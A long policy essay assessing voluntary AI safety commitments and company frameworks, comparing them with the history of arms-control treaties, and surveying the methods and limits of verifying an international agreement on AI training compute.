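Three of the original signers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had such a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one. Some of the nine newcomers might have published a framework anyway, but this is still the best evidence that signing changed what companies did, because the promise had a deadline and a result that anyone could see.

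Progress then stopped. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signers had still not kept the promise that November, including all three Chinese companies. The companies without a framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also include France's Mistral AI, America's Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

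Publishing a framework is also much easier than following a strict one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. They allow that low scores may be natural for a young industry. It is harder to excuse the wording, which they found was often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

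In the Seoul text, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high or describes them loosely can release almost anything without breaking the promise.

Outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). By then, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews.

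A company can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier promise to stop training a model whenever safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors continued. That reasoning resembles the argument about a race between nations, except that the rivals are companies, most of them American. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to reverse changes in the new version of the framework.

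### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored the companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

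Much depended on how Wang and colleagues read the promises. The commitment to share information, for example, became four tests with very different results:

| What a company had to show | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for developing shared safety standards | 16 |
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shares information on risks | 7 |
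| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company passed the first test by joining a consortium run by the American AI safety institute. They had committed only to "establish or join a forum", so a company could have kept this promise without ever speaking at a meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that passed the last test, had agreed to give the institute access to their models.

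The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images, and they mostly passed by default. The other eight averaged 84%.

The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The study gives this average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. Either figure may be too low, since a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in public. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, so a company can score low because it kept its work private or because it neglected the commitment.

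Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments before discussing the rest. They disagreed largely because the commitments were ambiguously worded. If trained scorers disagree about what a promise requires, a company can honestly believe it has kept a promise that its critics think it broke.

### Reports to the G7

In its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report their progress to the OECD by answering 39 questions. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025.

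Most answers were general and hard to verify. Many questions only required a yes or no, so companies could say they did something without explaining how. They described safety tests but rarely gave results, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questions submitted a report.

Bogen and colleagues think the process still has value, since writing a report can make a company notice gaps in its own procedures. The OECD has since revised the framework and invited new reports in 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. But organisations can take part only if they come from countries that belong to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that have adopted its AI principles. This excludes Chinese companies, so Americans cannot use the reports to learn what their main rivals are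 doing.

### Do agreements work in other fields?

Research on older agreements gives some idea of what to expect. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review of 224 studies of treaties in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise what they found:

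- Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects.
- Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.
- Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. Examples are financial sanctions and expulsion.
- Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency were not associated with better results.
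- Treaties that more countries had negotiated together tended to have weaker effects.

The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and studies have linked it to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

This evidence is discouraging for AI agreements, since most of them rely on transparency and none of the declarations has an enforcement mechanism. But the researchers combined outcomes as different as trade and child labour by converting them to z-statistics, which measure how far a result is from zero compared with its uncertainty. A large z-statistic can come from a large amount of data as well as a large effect. A few treaties may also have worked even where the overall result is "no measurable effect", because many others did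 not.

The link with enforcement may not be causal either, because countries are more willing to accept penalties for breaking a treaty if they already plan to keep it. This selection problem affects most research on promises. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than those countries would have done anyway.

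The AI studies have the same problem. Companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that joined in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already suited the commitments. The first group also had two more months to act, but both groups had over 15 months before they were scored. To find out what signing changed, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, or compare it with a similar company that didn't sign.

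Voluntary codes have done poorly by that standard. In 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code meant to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries that are short of them. Four years later, researchers asked people involved in four rich countries about the code's effects. Most reported no significant policy change as a direct result, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*.

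### When a promise becomes law

Defenders of declarations reply that direct compliance is the wrong effect to study. An agreement can put a subject on the agenda, give campaigners something to cite and supply wording for later laws. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* describes how a treaty could reduce smoking in this way, but it found no significant change in the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption after countries adopted the convention. The review of treaties partly supports the defenders, because it found larger effects just after signing than after ratification, when the legal duties begin. Negotiating and signing may change what governments consider normal, but governments may also sign when they are already changing course.

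The Seoul frameworks are the strongest example of this in AI. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly relies on these documents. The summit was only partly responsible, since Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and the summit text drew on it. But the summit turned the practice of three companies into an international expectation, which made it easier for legislators to require frameworks.

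The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as deadlines in American and European laws approached. It still finds that the documents "have weak teeth", and that some lack numerical thresholds or independent audits. The timing suggests that companies respond more to legal duties than to promises, although their models were becoming more dangerous over the same period, which may also explain the change.

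Other cases are weaker. The EU adopted the OECD's definition of AI, but a definition doesn't restrain anyone by itself. Japan's AI law follows "international guidelines", according to a G7 document (2025), but the law has no fines.

Agenda-setting can also work against safety. After the Seoul summit, governments turned from safety towards innovation, competition and national control of technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*.

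## What earlier attempts to control dual-use technologies show

Security agreements had no measurable effect overall in the pooled studies of treaties, but that average combines agreements that worked with others that failed badly. Governments have tried for more than a century to limit weapons, many of them based on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The table compares eight attempts on the same four questions.

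| Agreement | How useful was the weapon? | Could states check compliance without exposing secrets? | Which states mattered? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | Unknown at first, then useful against trenches | They could see its use, but not preparations | The European great powers | Both sides used gas from 1915 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Decisive | No | Two | Governments never adopted it |
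| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests were valuable, but could move underground | Yes, from outside the country | Three at first | Members tested underground instead |
| Non-proliferation treaty, 1968 | Decisive | Mostly, at civilian nuclear plants | Dozens that might have built a bomb | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Doubtful in battle | No | Mainly two | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
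| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Limited against a prepared army | Mostly | Mainly two, which held most of the stocks | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but a few attacks followed |
| Mine ban, 1997 | Cheap and useful for defending borders | Partly, since mines leave evidence | Many | Over 160 countries joined, without the largest powers, and five have left |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Useful against scattered troops | Partly, for the same reason | Many | Over 110 joined, without the largest powers, and one has left |

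### Gas, from The Hague to Ypres

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments adopted three binding treaties on new weapons, called declarations. In one, states promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The American delegate Alfred Mahan, a naval officer, opposed it, partly because nobody could judge the effects of a shell that had not yet been built.

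By early 1915, trenches had stopped almost all movement on the Western Front, and armies saw that gas might help them break through. On 22 April, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine towards the Allied lines. Because they had fired no projectiles, Germany could argue that it had kept to the wording of the ban on gas projectiles. Britain used gas that September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people. This comes close to a race to the bottom in the strict sense, since each side gave up restraint in response to the other.

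Governments banned the use of gas again in 1925. In the Second World War, the main European armies held large stocks of it but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, largely because they expected retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

### From the Baruch Plan to the non-proliferation treaty

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities worldwide and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union had no bombs yet and wanted the American ones destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto or open its territory to inspectors. The plan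 had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Later negotiators succeeded by asking for less. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. They resolved the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed with Britain. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development, and most nuclear tests in history came after it.

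Under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to build any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear plants. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure.

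The worst failures of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty happened outside the places that inspectors visited. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Iraq was a member and let inspectors into its declared plants while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. The inspectors discovered that work only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Germs without inspectors, chemicals with them

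President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after advisers questioned its military value. Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned these weapons completely but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme and hid much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A defector described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

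The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors visit these sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. Factories are allowed to cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

The inspectors have had less success with small or hidden quantities. Syria joined in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and gave them up, but investigators later concluded that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, about five months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none ever has.

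Inspections were only part of the reason the stockpiles were destroyed. The Cold War had ended by 1993 and the largest armies had better weapons, so it was much easier for them to agree to inspections of stockpiles they no longer wanted.

### Mines and cluster bombs

Campaigners and medium-sized countries negotiated the 1997 landmine ban outside the usual UN forum, where the consensus rule had prevented a complete ban. Countries also negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, outside that forum. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, but countries that joined the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and for years many armies of countries that had not joined also avoided using them.

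Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led some countries to leave weapons treaties they had joined. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the mine ban.

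These withdrawals are a clearer example of rivalry undoing a rule than most of the cuts to AI rules in the United States or Europe. Each government gave up a binding commitment and cited Russia, which had never accepted it. This suggests what might happen to an AI treaty without the leading powers if its members came to feel threatened by one of those powers. The withdrawals were not strictly a race to the bottom, however, because Russia had no ban to abandon.

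### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle to arms control is that inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Most explanations for the failure of arms control start with the fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete because a state could calm that fear by letting inspectors in.

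Their model has a minimum and a maximum level of openness. The minimum comes from the temptation to cheat. Suppose that secret arming succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded with probability τ. The cheat loses the benefit of the agreement, S, if the other side catches it or if it succeeds, because everyone then learns of the new weapon. If G is the gain from having the weapon and k is the cost of trying, and we ignore the small discount for delay, cheating doesn't pay when

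S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

For example, let λ be 0.2, G 40, k 1 and S 10. The average gain from cheating is then 7, so τ must be at least 62.5%. If spies and satellites can achieve that, the two sides need no inspections. If they can't, the state that might cheat has to allow inspections. At the maximum, the other side has learned so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement can work.

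The years between the world wars are a good test because the same governments limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Battleships took years to build in the open, where spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies were harder because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections could have worked, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany after 1918. But Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, as Coe and Vaynman document, and inspectors would have revealed this to France, which was relying on a British guarantee.

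The Biological Weapons Convention, which they do not examine, fits the theory less well. Spies could not reliably detect germ weapons, and inspections would have been intrusive, so the model implies that no agreement should have been possible. Governments signed one anyway, probably because the United States had already given up the weapons and had little to lose by signing. Later events fit the theory better. The Soviet Union cheated, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and company secrets without reliably catching violators.

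Coe and Vaynman also use their theory to explain Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that turns inspectors away from an AI data centre might likewise be hiding something other than a violation.

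Better inspection methods can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could show whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty eliminated a class of missiles, although the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

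### Telling civilian from military use

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined two features that might explain why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much inspectors must see. The other is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might discover. Agreements should be easiest when the uses look different and the technology has a narrow role. They should be close to impossible in what they call the "dead zone", where the uses look alike and the technology is widely used.

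Anti-satellite weapons fit this prediction. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and both militaries relied heavily on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle. American officials thought that checking spacecraft closely enough would expose military and commercial secrets. Three rounds of talks failed, even though the two countries agreed on strict inspections for missiles in the same period.

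Chemical weapons are a tougher test because factories all over the world handle chemicals that could go into weapons, yet this class of weapon has the most thorough inspections. Vaynman and Volpe reply that chemical weapons had only a narrow role in armies, so inspectors would learn little about other forces, and that chemical companies obtained limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. This is plausible, but it means that wide civilian use alone doesn't put a technology in the dead zone. For AI, how widely militaries use it may therefore matter more.

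The two theories share an author but sometimes explain the same event differently. The superpowers could not agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe point out that by then military missiles stood in silos and no longer looked like space rockets. Neither theory explains why the largest powers refused to ban landmines. They wanted to keep the mines, and no inspection method would have changed that.

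### What an AI treaty would count

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They think military and civilian systems will look alike, with the differences hidden in code, and that both armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that governments limit how states use AI rather than what AI they possess. Such a rule needs no inspections, but, as with gas in 1915, other countries would discover a violation only after the harm was done.

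Most proposals for verifying AI agreements try to get round the first problem by checking the size of training runs, the computations that produce a model. A limit on size applies to every model, whatever its purpose. Inspectors then have to find and watch large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects and come from only a few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. This concentration gives governments something like the control over AI that the scarcity of uranium and plutonium gives them over nuclear weapons.

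Counting chips does not solve the second problem, because a data centre that trains a model also holds the developer's most valuable secrets, customers' data and perhaps an intelligence agency's work.

The proposals also differ on how large a training run should be allowed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them, four of which would ban training above a certain size. Those four set limits from 10^24 to 10^27 computing operations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would require continuous checks on how declared data centres use their chips.

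### What each method could detect

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that:

1. each declared use of chips really happened as described
2. it followed the rules
3. known data centres did no other large-scale work
4. nobody has a hidden data centre.

A violator will look for the weakest of these checks, so an agreement is only about as reliable as that one.

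*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes some of the simpler tools, such as a registry of chip production and cameras to monitor the chips for changes. The table compares the main methods. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry that follows chips from factory to data centre | New chips that go missing | Chips sold or smuggled before the registry began |
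| Satellite images and electricity records | Hidden data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s or more | Smaller or well-disguised ones |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Someone adding, removing or altering chips | What the chips are computing |
| Power sensors, network monitors and repeats of sample calculations | Large training runs that don't match what the operator declared | Small jobs, and everything at undeclared sites |
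| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Any violation that enough people know about | Small, loyal teams |

Hidden data centres are the hardest part of verification, as undeclared sites were in Iraq. A centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000-chip detection threshold on one open-source study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden centres of up to 100,000 H100s.

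Existing chips are also hard to account for. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace all but about a million of the rest.

### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

The AI equivalent of the sensor at the missile factory gate is "confidential computing", which gives inspectors only the information they are allowed to have. A developer and an inspector both supply encrypted data to a program they have examined in advance, and the program returns a result such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can compare it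 with the operator's declarations. This method does not cover undeclared computers.

None of these tools is ready for use against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and they consider whistleblower schemes and interviews closest to ready. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, software can identify AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to fool it. Chips that securely count their own calculations could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

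Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. The IAEA takes this approach at nuclear plants, using seals and cameras. A cruder method that already works is for governments to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests this as a last resort. It would reveal few secrets but stop all the useful work the chips do.

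### Copying, distillation and efficiency

Deleting an AI model is harder to verify than destroying a chemical shell, which inspectors can watch burn. One of the best freely downloadable models takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers routinely make many copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a government could destroy every copy and still have no way to prove it. A model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips everywhere, so Barnett wants governments to stop such models before anyone trains them.

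Distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one, makes limits on training easier to evade. The copier needs far less computing power than the original developer and may need only ordinary internet access to the stronger model, so a chip registry would show nothing unusual. The EU, Britain and the United States under Biden's order all relied on developers' own figures for computing power. As Ansari notes, none had an independent way to detect distillation or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that got round a threshold. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it is better at spreading abilities than at creating new ones. A treaty that kept anyone from training a more dangerous model would remove much of the problem.

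As training becomes more efficient, any fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective. Barnett collects estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slower rate, 10,000 chips would be enough about two years from now, and at the faster rate, about seven months from now. After that, a hidden data centre could be too small for satellites to find.

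The higher estimates of algorithmic progress may exaggerate the danger from small data centres. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes in how developers build and train models. Both help more as computing power grows. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a secret project with few chips would benefit less from published research than a large company would.

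AI developers can also spread a training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect this to make training harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls on chips will still help. Governments could monitor smaller sites, but that would require more inspections and expose more secrets.

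A longer-lasting agreement might have to limit research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, some aimed at secret projects. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is feasible while there are few of them but would be far less effective if AI systems did the research. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the conclusion that governments must act soon suits that position. The technical obstacles exist regardless of the institute's position, though, and some are reasons to doubt the treaty it wants.

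Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. By that standard, an AI treaty could succeed as the non-proliferation treaty has, by slowing the spread of a technology it can't stop.

### Choosing a precedent

On the four questions, AI is most like nuclear weapons in how useful governments expect it to be, and most like biological weapons in how hard it is to inspect. The number of states needed is the most encouraging answer, because an agreement could start with just the United States and China. Barnett warns that this may change as more countries acquire chips.

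AI also has far greater commercial value than any of the weapons in these treaties. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that economic competition would keep driving AI development even if governments settled their military rivalry. Chemical companies could accept inspectors because the chemical weapons treaty left nearly all of their business alone, but a limit on the largest training runs would restrict the main product of some of the world's richest companies.

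People who write about AI treaties tend to use the nuclear precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models dominate proposals for dealing with catastrophic risks and international security. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that it uses nuclear cases deliberately, partly because AI researchers already know them and several comparisons would "fragment our argument". Relying on one precedent may make the argument easier to follow, but it is a poor way to find out whether arms control would work for AI. The conclusion would depend on the treaty chosen, since the Chemical Weapons Convention alone would suggest that inspections work and the Biological Weapons Convention alone would suggest that great powers cheat.

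Comparing many cases reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Vaynman and Volpe covered all 24 weapon technologies that met their criteria, but they had to judge how "distinguishable" each one was while knowing which negotiations had failed. Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. All three involved bitter rivals, so these cases might overstate how often the fear of inspectors prevents an agreement.

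Historians also disagree about why the successful treaties happened. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The non-proliferation treaty fits that account, since it let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons while most other countries went without. If Cameron is right, the United States and China may find it easier to agree on keeping powerful AI from everyone else than on limiting themselves.

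In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks whether rivals want to negotiate in the first place. Better sensors and chip registries would make an AI agreement easier to enforce, but they matter little to a government that expects to win the race and sees no reason to accept limits.
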